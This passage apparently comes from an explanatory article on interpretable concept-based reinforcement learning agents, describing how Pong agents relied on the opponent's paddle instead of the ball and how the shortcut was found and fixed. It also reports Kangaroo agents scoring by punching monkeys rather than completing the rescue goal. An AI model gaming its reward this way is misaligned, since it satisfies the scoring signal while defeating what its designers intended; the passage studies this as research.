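The decision tree for Pong showed that the agent based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, and the correlation between the vertical positions of the paddle and the ball is above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable cue.

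Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent's paddle invisible while it continued to play. This would not have hindered an agent that tracked the ball, but both the pixel-based agents and the SCoBots fell to the level of random play. The concept layer had not prevented the shortcut of relying on the opponent's position, because that position was one of its concepts.

It did make the shortcut easy to find, because the tree showed which relation the agent used. Saliency maps for the pixel-based agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which gave no reason to suspect a shortcut.

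It also made the problem easy to fix. When Delfosse and colleagues left the opponent out of the list of objects, the resulting agent could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible paddle. They didn't try training a pixel-based agent with the opponent hidden, which might have worked just as well once someone knew about the problem.

In another game, Kangaroo, agents collected more points by punching monkeys than by climbing to rescue the young kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the distance to the young kangaroo, and the agent then completed the level. The concepts helped them write a better reward, but the failure was in the original reward, so this result doesn't show whether a concept layer improves generalization.

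Deleting a concept worked much better in Pong than in most of the bird experiments, probably because the concepts were well grounded. The agents got object positions almost perfectly from the game's memory, so the ball's recorded position could not depend on the opponent's paddle. When Delfosse and colleagues made the detector miss 5% of objects and added position errors of about three pixels, agents that kept the neural network instead of the tree still learned about as well on every game except Kangaroo. The researchers did not repeat the invisible-paddle test with these errors.

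*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) later built agents of this kind from components trained without supervision, so they don't need to read the game's memory. Delfosse and colleagues note that the agents score lower at test time with positions from an unsupervised detector than with the near-perfect ones.
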